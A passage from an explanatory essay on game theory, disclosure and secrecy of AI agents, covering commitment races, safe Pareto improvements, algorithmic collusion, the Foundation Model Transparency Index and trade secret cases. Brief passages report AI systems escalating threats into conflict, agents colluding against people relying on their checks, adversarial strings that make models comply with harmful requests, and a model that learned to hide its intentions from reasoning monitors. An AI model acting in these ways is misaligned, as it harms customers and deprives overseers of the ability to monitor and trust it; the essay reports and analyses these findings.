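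Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows bad outcomes in this game as well as good ones. Suppose both players submit a program that dares 40% of the time against its own copy and always dares against anything else. They crash in 16% of encounters, and each averages 1.08, although both could have had 3 by swerving. If only one player switches programs, that player does no better, because the other's program will then always dare, and the best reply is to swerve, which gives a payoff of 1.

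### Commitment races

If the first player to commit wins, both have a reason to hurry. Suppose player 1 can commit to daring now, before seeing whether player 2 has committed, and thinks the chance that player 2 has is *x*. Committing yields 5(1 − *x*) − 9*x* = 5 − 14*x* on average. Player 1 could instead wait, swerve if player 2 has committed, and otherwise settle for both swerving, which yields 3 − 2*x* on average. Committing is better whenever *x* is below 1/6. If both players estimate a risk below 1/6 and commit, they crash.

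Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could happen between advanced AI systems. He argues that agents that care only about the consequences of their actions will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and will themselves give in to credible threats. Each does better if the others learn of its commitments before making their own, so it is tempted to commit before thinking carefully. In his example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who makes unfair demands, but they define fairness slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war.

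One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would be under pressure to commit early, before they had worked out which commitments are better. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its code, and others could find that commitment more credible. He presents this as a possible danger and says he isn't certain it is a big one.

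Agents that can read each other's code avoid incompatible demands only if they read it before they commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may commit during that delay.

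An agent might try to escape threats by refusing to look at other agents' commitments until it has made its own. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed a solution along these lines for artificial superintelligence (ASI), but a note added within days reported a potentially fatal flaw. The paper's remaining, more modest claim is that the method might stop slightly incompatible demands from escalating into disaster.

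### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents can instead make the demands they would have made anyway, but agree beforehand on a less destructive way to settle a clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such an agreement a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off as the original game would have, however that game would have gone.

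In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default, both raise armies, because a country without one can be invaded. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to send only their leaders, with no armies, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war:

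| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | Payoffs the commissions pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only country 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The first and last columns are identical, so the commissions should behave as they would have with armies. The only change is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If the commissions used the real payoffs without armies, demanding would be the dominant strategy and each country would always get 1. That would be worse for a country that would otherwise have got the desert to itself.

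The countries don't need to know how their commissions will play. For example, if the commissions play the game's symmetric equilibrium, each makes a demand one time in four, so they clash one time in sixteen. Each country then averages a payoff of 1 under the agreement, up from 0.75.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose a dominated move and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each side's instructions must also depend on the other's, because a country with an army gains 5 against a country without one. Each side therefore has to read the other's instructions, so the remedy for dangerous commitments requires the same transparency that makes those commitments credible.

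Agents may demand more once a clash would hurt them less. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an agent could reassure its counterparty by making the same demands whether or not the counterparty accepts the agreement. Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which brings back the bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that can renegotiate after a clash. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers such a program and ends up with at least the lowest payoff that any efficient outcome would give them. In the game of chicken above, that means a payoff of at least 1 instead of −9.

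Some games allow a safe improvement only with help from outside. Every outcome of this game of chicken is worth 6 in total except the crash, which is worth −18. The players can't raise both payoffs in the other outcomes, even by paying each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a contract to an outsider:

1. The players commit to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving.
2. If both write "dare", they swerve in reality, getting 3 each, and each pays the outsider 12. Both end up with −9, as in a crash, so their incentives don't change. Any other result gives them their usual payoffs.
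3. The outsider pays for the contract in advance. If each player writes "dare" one time in six, the contract is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The players share this sum and keep it whatever happens.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of agreement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9. Agreements that combined payments between the players with this kind of symbolic game made safe improvements substantially more common than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one improvement, because every payment benefits one player at the other's expense.

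### Gaming published rules

People may also change their behaviour to satisfy a published rule without having the quality it is meant to detect. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which chooses a rule for sorting people, and a Contestant, who learns the rule and can then alter their own data at a cost.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with scores spread evenly, and only those with a true score of at least 50 will repay. A loan is worth 20 to an applicant, and each point of faked score costs 1. If the lender publishes a pass mark of 50, everyone with a true score between 30 and 50 fakes the difference. One applicant in five then gets a loan and fails to repay it.

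The lender can respond by publishing a pass mark of 70. Applicants with a true score of 50 or more can reach it for at most 20, while the others would have to spend more than the loan is worth. The lender now makes no mistakes, but honest applicants with scores between 50 and 70 must inflate them, at an average cost of 10. Real cases are harder because costs differ between people and between kinds of data. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means no one knows an efficient method that works in every case.

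If a lender keeps its rule secret and applicants know nothing about it, the lender can use a pass mark of 50 because nobody will know what to fake. But if the secret pass mark is 70 and applicants guess that it is 50, those with true scores between 50 and 70 won't inflate them, and the lender will reject people who would have repaid. A leak would also favour applicants with inside knowledge.

Legal scholars disagree about how much secrecy the threat of gaming justifies. In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe a cycle in which people game an algorithm and its operator changes it in response. They argue that the law should account for how its rules, including disclosure rules, affect what both sides do. In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that even after substantial disclosure, people can game algorithms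 in fewer situations than decision-makers suggest, and that decision-makers tend to prefer more secrecy than is good for society.

Their argument is strongest when the rule measures something that is hard to fake or worth encouraging. If a lender rewards paying bills on time, applicants who start doing so just to satisfy the rule may become better borrowers. The case for secrecy is stronger when a fraud filter relies on a superficial clue, such as a phrase that swindlers happen to use and could easily drop.

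### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Readable programs can do harm when they help players cooperate at someone else's expense. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the robbers cooperate by staying silent, which hurts the prosecutor's case. Competing sellers can do the same to their customers. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them 4, and 100 customers will each buy one from the cheaper shop for up to 10. Normally, the shops undercut each other until the price is close to 4. But both could submit a program that charges 10 if the other shop's program is identical and 4 otherwise. Each shop then earns 300. A shop that switches to another program can't make a profit, because its rival will charge 4. Together, the customers pay 600 more than they would if the price were 4.

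Pricing algorithms may be able to keep prices high without reading each other's code. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) found in simulations that simple learning algorithms came to charge high prices without communicating, and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted them. The algorithms in these studies could respond to each other's prices over time, whereas programs that read each other's code could sustain a high price in a single encounter.

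A regulator could also read the shops' programs, and the line that checks for an identical rival would be strong evidence of collusion. An algorithm that has learned to keep prices high may contain no such line. Duclaux and colleagues raise a similar concern about AI agents that developers set to check one another, because agents that know enough about each other to cooperate might collude against the people relying on those checks.

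### Secrecy and security

Publishing an agent's code also shows attackers how it works. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a stolen key quickly, but replacing the whole system takes much longer. Publishing the system also lets outside experts find flaws before an enemy does. Alice's coin-tossing program meets the same standard, since Bob can know everything about it except the toss.

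The principle is harder to apply when there is no key to keep secret. A fraud filter looks for clues, and a criminal who learns them can avoid them all. The owner of a neural network also cannot withhold one small part and safely publish the rest, because someone with a copy of the weights can privately search for inputs that make the network misbehave.

Peter Swire (2004) argued that secrecy, such as hiding a trap, works well against an enemy who attacks once but much less well against attackers who can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they find. On this view, secrecy gives little lasting protection to an AI agent that anyone can query thousands of times. It may still help briefly, for example while developers fix a newly discovered flaw.

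Experience with language models supports both sides. Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) used the published weights of several models to find strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. Access to the weights made the search easier, but many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, whose weights the researchers had never seen.

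## Why do companies keep their systems closed when openness would earn trust?

Publishing an agent's code can expose the agent to manipulation, threats and attack. But a company whose agent deserves trust should still be worse off if it discloses nothing. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that when sellers can prove how good their products are, buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality, so nearly every seller ends up disclosing.

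### Why silence should unravel

The argument assumes that a seller can stay silent but can't lie. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows the quality, and buyers pay what they expect it to be.

1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 1/2.
2. Sellers with quality above 1/2 would then do better to prove it.
3. Buyers would conclude that any seller still silent had quality below 1/2, and would pay only 1/4.
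4. Sellers with quality above 1/4 would then disclose too, and so on, until only the very worst had nothing to gain.

Economists call this process unravelling. If "quality" means the probability that an agent will cooperate, unravelling should also apply to a company that could show counterparties its agent's code. A company with a fairly trustworthy agent would disclose the code to avoid being mistaken for a company with a worse one.

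### When disclosure is costly

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops partway if disclosure has a cost, such as giving useful information to competitors. Suppose disclosure costs a seller *c*, and all sellers with quality below some level *t* stay silent. Their average quality is *t*/2, so that is what buyers pay them. A seller with quality exactly *t* must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent:

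*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosure | Share of sellers who stay silent | Price of a silent seller's product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 0.5 |

A seller's silence is weaker evidence of poor quality when disclosure costs more. At a cost of 0.25, for example, a seller with quality 0.49 stays silent even though its product is almost average.

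Buyers may not know what disclosure would cost a particular seller. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of the sellers at each level can disclose for free, while the other half face a cost so high that they never do. If buyers pay *s* for a silent seller's product, the sellers who can disclose for free will stay silent when their quality is below *s*. The average quality of all silent sellers is then (*s*² + 1)/(2*s* + 2). Setting this equal to *s* gives a price of about 0.41, not far below the overall average of 0.5. Sellers with poor products can therefore stay silent without a good reason for secrecy, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who have one.

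### Whether people punish silence

Unravelling also requires buyers to be suspicious enough. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. Revealing the number was free and senders could not lie, so in theory all senders except those who saw a 1 had a reason to reveal it.

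Senders usually revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones. When a sender stayed silent, receivers guessed too high on average. Senders predicted these guesses accurately on average, and many withheld low numbers because they expected receivers to overestimate them. Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

Customers of AI companies seldom get such feedback. Someone who relies on a closed agent may never find out what the company could have disclosed, so they have little chance to learn how suspicious to be when it discloses nothing.

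### The developer's own calculation

In the quality example, every product sells whether or not the seller discloses. Disclosure changes only who gets the money, so its cost is a pure loss for buyers and sellers taken together. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, disclosure can create value by turning mutual defection into mutual cooperation.

Suppose it costs a developer *k* to disclose its agent's code. Doing so enables *n* cooperative encounters, each worth 2 to the developer and 2 to a counterparty, where both would otherwise have got 0. The developer gains 2*n* and so discloses only if 2*n* is greater than *k*. The two sides together gain 4*n*, so disclosure is worthwhile for them whenever 4*n* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 100:

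| Cooperative encounters | Developer's net gain | Net gain of both sides together | Does the developer disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −60 | −20 | No |
| 40 | −20 | 60 | No |
| 60 | 20 | 140 | Yes |

With 40 encounters, the developer stays closed even though disclosure would bring a joint gain of 60. The counterparties could persuade it to disclose by paying it a little over 20 in total. One large customer could easily arrange that, but forty strangers probably couldn't, since each would prefer to let the others pay.

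Others may also gain some of what the developer loses through disclosure. If 70 of the 100 is profit that moves to rivals who copy the system, the combined loss is only 30, and disclosure is worthwhile overall with as few as eight encounters. But a developer that expects rivals to take most of its profit may not build the system at all.

The calculation assumes that disclosure earns trust. For a large neural network, *n* may be small, because few counterparties can predict its behavior from its weights. A developer may then gain little by publishing the weights, even if its agent is trustworthy.

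### Secrecy as a principal-agent problem

A company can always say that disclosure would do it too much harm. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, so a company can make it whether or not it is true. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) extend their earlier work on gaming to this problem. They argue that companies and public bodies that make decisions with algorithms are, to varying degrees, agents of the public and, like other agents, may put their own interests before their principal's. They may cite trade secrets or gaming to hide bias, poor design or a lack of effort.

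Cofone and Strandburg propose telling honest claims of a need for secrecy from excuses by looking at an algorithm's error profile, meaning how often it makes each kind of mistake and for which groups of people. A decision-maker can publish its algorithm's error rates without revealing how the algorithm works, so neither protecting trade secrets nor preventing gaming is a reason to withhold them.

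For example, suppose a lender loses 100 on each loan that a borrower fails to repay. Rejecting someone who would have repaid costs the lender 10 in profit and the applicant 50. A lender that counts only its own losses will reject anyone whose chance of defaulting is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If it also counted applicants' losses from wrongful rejection, it would reject only people above 37.5%. Even without seeing the code, a regulator who found many wrongful rejections and few bad loans would have grounds to ask whose interests the algorithm served.

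A system can have a good reason to make one kind of error more often than another. A medical test, for example, should raise some false alarms if missing a disease is much worse. Cofone and Strandburg therefore propose that lopsided errors or strong disparities between social groups should create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the decision-maker can rebut.

They also see options between complete secrecy and complete openness. Applicants, the general public and competitors use information in different ways, so a rule could require different disclosures to each group, or disclosure in stages. They think companies could usually disclose the characteristics of their training data and the main design parameters without harming innovation or helping people game the system. On this view, companies can legitimately keep much less secret than they tend to claim.

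Error profiles work best for algorithms that make many similar decisions whose results someone later checks. Cofone and Strandburg intend their framework to cover AI agents too, but an agent that negotiates a few unusual deals may produce too few comparable cases to reveal a pattern.

### Openness as a competitive strategy

Even a company with nothing to hide has to consider its competitors. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how competition affects the openness of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Their theoretical model has three companies and two periods. An incumbent developer sets a licence fee and decides how open to make its foundation model. A deployer then adapts that model for its own users. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival model, and the deployer chooses between the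 two.

Openness means providing information, tools and rights that make the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt, which encourages the deployer to use it more. But some of what the incumbent publishes, such as adaptation tools, also makes the rival's model cheaper to adopt. Meanwhile, the deployer learns from experience how to get good results from the incumbent's model, which gives it a reason to stay. Xu and colleagues find conditions under which the incumbent's best strategy depends on how much this experience helps:

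| Value of the deployer's experience | Licence fee | Openness | Deployer's choice in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Full | Switches to the entrant |
| Medium | High | Restricted | Stays with the incumbent |
| High | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays with the incumbent |

When experience counts for little, the incumbent expects to lose the deployer, so it opens its system completely and charges as much as it can before the deployer leaves. When experience counts for more, the deployer is worth keeping, and the incumbent withholds whatever would help the rival. When experience counts for a great deal, the incumbent charges a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. That experience keeps the deployer loyal even if the incumbent reveals somewhat more.

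A law that requires full openness can backfire in this last case. It makes the rival's model so attractive that the incumbent can't keep the deployer, so the incumbent has no reason to hold its fee down.

A simplified example shows how this can do harm. Suppose the deployer has 100 possible uses for the model, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10. For each use, it pays the licence fee and the cost of adapting the model.

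- **Without the law**, the fee is 0.5 and adaptation costs 2.5. The 70 uses worth more than 3 go ahead. They are worth 6.5 on average, so after the cost of adaptation they bring a total gain of 70 × 4 = 280. (The fee only moves money from one company to the other.)
- **With the law**, adaptation costs only 2, but the incumbent raises its fee to 4, which earns it the most in a single period. Only the 40 uses worth more than 6 go ahead. They are worth 8 on average, for a total gain of 40 × 6 = 240.

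The law causes a loss of 40 in the first period, so it does more harm than good unless cheaper adaptation of the rival's model brings a gain of at least 40 in the second. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the rival's model. The incumbent then finds it harder to keep the deployer, with or without the law, so it has less reason to offer the low fee that the law would remove.

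In some cases, a subsidy for using AI models leads the incumbent to raise its fee by more than the subsidy and to become less open.

In this model, openness attracts customers by cutting their costs, and the model leaves out trust. The results therefore cover part of what a company loses by being open and omit what it could earn by being trusted. The model also treats full openness as an extreme case, while existing laws require much less.

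### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how much they disclose about how they built their main model, what the model is like, and how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

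| Company | Score out of 100 | Weights of main model | Business model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | Closed | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed | Both |
| Google | 41 | Closed | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open | Both |
| Meta | 31 | Open | Consumers |
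| Alibaba | 26 | Open | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | Closed | Both |

The average was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the decline because the indicators and the companies both changed. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. The nine companies that appeared in both years averaged 49 in 2025, down from about 55, so most of the fall comes from which companies were in the sample. Two of those nine, IBM and Writer, improved a great deal.

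Individual answers show clearer signs of a decline. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (word fragments). Neither company disclosed this information in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 14 of the 19 the researchers approached to 7 of 23. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still reported the 2025 edition as the current one.

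As in the laboratory experiment, companies disclose good news more readily than bad. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published the results of a pre-release risk evaluation alongside the model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which would help readers judge whether a high score reflects ability or memorisation. Since none did, leaving this out doesn't make any one company look worse than the others.

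Silence does sometimes attract criticism. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the Index team, reports that British lawmakers questioned whether Google had kept its public commitments when it was late in publishing documentation for Gemini 2.5.

The Index measures openness about a company's practices, which is different from access to an agent's rule. Most of its indicators cover topics such as energy use, data workers' pay and usage statistics. A few concern the rule directly, including whether the company publishes the model's weights, architecture and system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). DeepSeek scored 40 points lower than Writer but published its model's weights, so a counterparty can run and test the model privately, as Alice did with Bobble's AI.

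### Companies' reasons for withholding

Google gave the most specific reasons. It said publishing the computing power used in training, along with the model's size and other details, could help competitors work out its methods and attackers find weaknesses. It withheld details about training data partly because someone could use them to plant harmful data. It also considered the total cost of its models highly confidential and pointed out that the industry has no standard way to report environmental effects.

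Anthropic's report cites competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 of the 100 indicators. The Index team prepared that report and Anthropic then commented on it, so the wording may not be Anthropic's own. Amazon acknowledged withholding information on 33 indicators. In its answers about training data and computing power, as Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* records them, it repeatedly states that it does not disclose the information publicly but gives no reason. (CRFM is the Stanford research centre that hosts the Index.)

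Wan and colleagues suggest other motives. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to reveal training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one of them. Publishing a model's risks could also help customers sue. In these cases disclosure is risky because of what it reveals, so a company with more to hide faces a greater risk.

Companies facing similar pressures make different choices. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency depends mostly on how much each company values it. But companies probably also differ in how much they would lose by disclosing. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so a rival would gain less from learning how IBM built it than from learning how a leading model was built. Companies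 were also most secretive about the models that appear to have used the most computing power. Verrecchia's theory predicts this pattern if those companies have the most to lose from copying, but the same pattern would appear if they had the most to hide.

Some companies cite security too broadly. Google and Anthropic withheld other information on security grounds, but both published enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn the point for disclosing this. Wan and colleagues argue that this much disclosure does little or no harm to security.

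### Hidden reasoning and fear of copying

Trust and competition conflict most clearly over models' written reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and its own ability to monitor the reasoning, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

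The point about monitoring has some merit. OpenAI wanted to read reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable, and it didn't want to show users whatever that reasoning might contain. In its later experiments, a model trained to avoid incriminating reasoning learned to hide its intentions, which supports the first part of this argument. But hiding the text from users leaves a counterparty unable to check it, as OpenAI can, for signs of a plan to defect.

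In February 2025, Anthropic began showing users the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said it did this partly to build trust, because seeing the reasoning made the model's answers easier to understand and check. It also warned that attackers might study the reasoning to find ways around the model's safeguards. Three months later, with Claude 4, it began summarising the longest passages of reasoning.

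Reasoning text is valuable to competitors because they can train their own models on it, a process called distillation. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025, when it released its reasoning model R1. It used about 800,000 examples produced with R1 to train much smaller models, whose results in mathematics and programming improved considerably. The same month, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later said that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by those models. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, so if any copying took place, the visible answers must have been useful enough to rivals.

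The value of secrecy depends partly on how quickly competitors catch up. Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes opacity as a competitive asset and cites an estimate that open models lag closed ones by five to twelve months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to one from the research group Epoch AI. A shorter lag might make secrecy less worthwhile, since a company would soon lose its lead anyway. But if rivals are catching up by copying, the company may decide it needs more secrecy.

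Most companies still prefer to keep control of their systems. According to the 2026 AI Index, a separate annual report from Stanford, the most common way to release a notable model in 2025 was through an API, a connection that lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's computers. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) notes that customers must then judge the model mainly by its documentation and observed performance. They are in the same position as a counterparty who knows only an agent's past behavior.

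### Where openness pays

Business customers appear to reward disclosure. The four companies in the Transparency Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers and about 23 for the two that focus on consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safeguards. IBM appeals to this concern in advertising that contrasts its models with others trained on pirated data. A large business customer also gains enough from disclosure to pay for it, which can make disclosure worthwhile for the developer.

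These averages come from very few companies. Amazon also sells its models mainly to businesses and scored only 39. One company that declined to take part said that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that serve businesses. Customers may be satisfied with private disclosure under a confidentiality agreement, but a counterparty outside the agreement learns nothing from it.

Some companies publish weights because openness brings in business. Xu and colleagues give the example of Alibaba, which lets anyone download its Qwen models but charges customers to run them on its cloud service. By August 2026, other developers had published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen. In July 2026, a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on a single supplier.

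Companies can also become more or less open as their position changes. Meta made the weights of its Llama models widely available through 2025, but kept those of Muse Spark closed in 2026. OpenAI became somewhat more open in August 2025, when it released the open-weight gpt-oss models, but it kept its leading models closed. Companies make this decision for each new model, so past openness doesn't commit them to staying open.

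Developers who release a model's weights rarely release everything else. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. For a counterparty, not seeing the system prompt may be more serious, because the same weights can produce cooperation or defection depending on the instructions.

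Companies have been more willing to publish system prompts. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since 2024. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, started publishing Grok's prompts, and said it hoped this would strengthen trust. It was still one of the two lowest scorers in the Transparency Index later that year. A prompt is short and reveals little about how a company trains its models, so publishing one is an easy way to answer critics. But outsiders still can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

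## How does the law protect secrecy, and when does it force disclosure?

The law largely favors a company that wants to keep its agent's code closed, because trade secret law protects information that its owner has kept hidden. Courts and regulators can sometimes make the company disclose the code, but usually only to themselves or to someone in a legal dispute.

### What counts as a trade secret

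The federal definition, in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers nearly any business or technical information, including programs and codes. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries, divides the legal test into three elements:

1. The information is actually secret. People who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
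2. The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
3. It has independent economic value because it is secret.

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) sets out the same three elements in slightly different words. An agent's source code, weights or system prompt can meet both definitions.

Trade secret law doesn't give the owner a monopoly in either place, because competitors may work out the secret for themselves or reverse engineer a product they have lawfully obtained, although in the EU a contract can forbid reverse engineering. Cofone and Strandburg explain that a secret normally lasts only as long as this takes, but that reverse engineering can be nearly impossible for decision-making systems, which their owners run in private. An agent that runs on its developer's own computers is in the same position, so its code may stay secret much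 longer than the design of a machine that anyone can buy and take apart.

### Why the duty to guard a secret rewards opacity

The second element makes legal protection depend on the owner's efforts to keep the information secret. These efforts needn't be perfect. Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive*, a law firm's guide, describes a case in which a court accepted using a password system and limiting the information to a few people as reasonable steps, despite a security breach. But a company must restrict access before it knows which secrets it will want to defend in court, so the safe policy is to restrict nearly everything.

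A company also can't make published code secret again, but it can publish closed code at any time. If it is unsure whether openness would benefit it, it therefore has a reason to wait.

The law allows a company to share a secret with people who promise to keep it. This is one of the best arguments for trade secret law, since a company that couldn't sue a partner for leaking its code might not show the code to anyone. But the risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the code, the chance that at least one of 40 readers will do so is about 33%. A court can award damages for a leak but can't undo it. An agent that deals with strangers would also need a confidentiality agreement with each of them before showing them its code.

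### How disclosure can create liability

A developer might not have the right to publish everything in its agent. The code may contain a supplier's software, and the prompt may contain a customer's confidential instructions. Under the United States Code, disclosing another company's trade secret without its consent is misappropriation if the discloser knows of a duty to keep it secret. European law also forbids disclosing a trade secret in breach of a confidentiality agreement.

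Publishing information can also create legal risk. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that make deceptive claims about their products, and California forbids developers of the most advanced AI models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. A company that publishes a detailed account of how its agent behaves risks breaking these rules if the account is inaccurate. Publishing nothing leaves regulators no statement to challenge. Even an accurate account can help an injured customer sue, by showing that the company knew about a flaw.

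Trade secret law makes exceptions for some disclosures. In the EU, people may reveal a trade secret when the law requires it, and courts must dismiss claims against people who revealed wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. US law protects people who report a suspected crime in confidence to an official or a lawyer. None of these exceptions helps a developer that wants to publish a supplier's code to earn a counterparty's trust.

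### Loomis and the secret risk score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a secret algorithm in sentencing. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. It rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

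Northpointe, which made COMPAS, would not disclose how the program weighed its factors because it considered that a trade secret. Loomis argued that this kept him from checking whether the judge had relied on accurate information. He also objected that the program used data about groups to judge him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account.

The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had seen his scores and could check the answers and criminal record they were based on, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required sentencing reports to warn judges about the program's weaknesses, including the secrecy of its weights.

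Loomis could check the inputs and see the output, but he couldn't see the rule that connected them. Rebecca Wexler, a legal scholar, has described how the same kind of secrecy affected Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. After a parole board turned him down, he found a mistaken answer on his COMPAS form. Because the weights were secret, he couldn't show how much the mistake had raised his score.

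### Pickett and the source code

The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) gave a defendant much more access. In April 2017, two police officers saw two men fire into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person. They arrested Pickett and another man nearby, and found two guns and a ski mask along the routes the men had taken. Some of the DNA samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. Its program, TrueAllele, estimates how much more likely a sample is if it contains a particular person's DNA than if it contains a stranger's. It linked Pickett to one of the guns and the mask.

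Before the trial judge could admit this evidence, he had to decide whether scientists generally accepted the method. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so that their expert, Nathaniel Adams, could check whether the program did what its makers claimed. Cybergenetics offered to let him read the code on the company's computer, under supervision and on camera, and take only handwritten notes. Any breach would carry an automatic $1 million penalty. Adams objected that he also needed to run the code. The trial judge refused to order wider access.

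The appeal court reversed that decision. It held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the source code of new DNA software of this kind, along with records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. In judging that need, a court should consider:

- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from experts
- how specific the request is
- how the court can protect the company's intellectual property
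- any other relevant facts of the case.

The court found that Pickett had met this test. It accepted that the code was a trade secret, partly because Cybergenetics had guarded it so closely, but concluded that a protective order could keep it confidential. Such an order lets named people use the material for the case, with penalties for revealing it, so the public would still not see the code.

### What reading the code can add to testing

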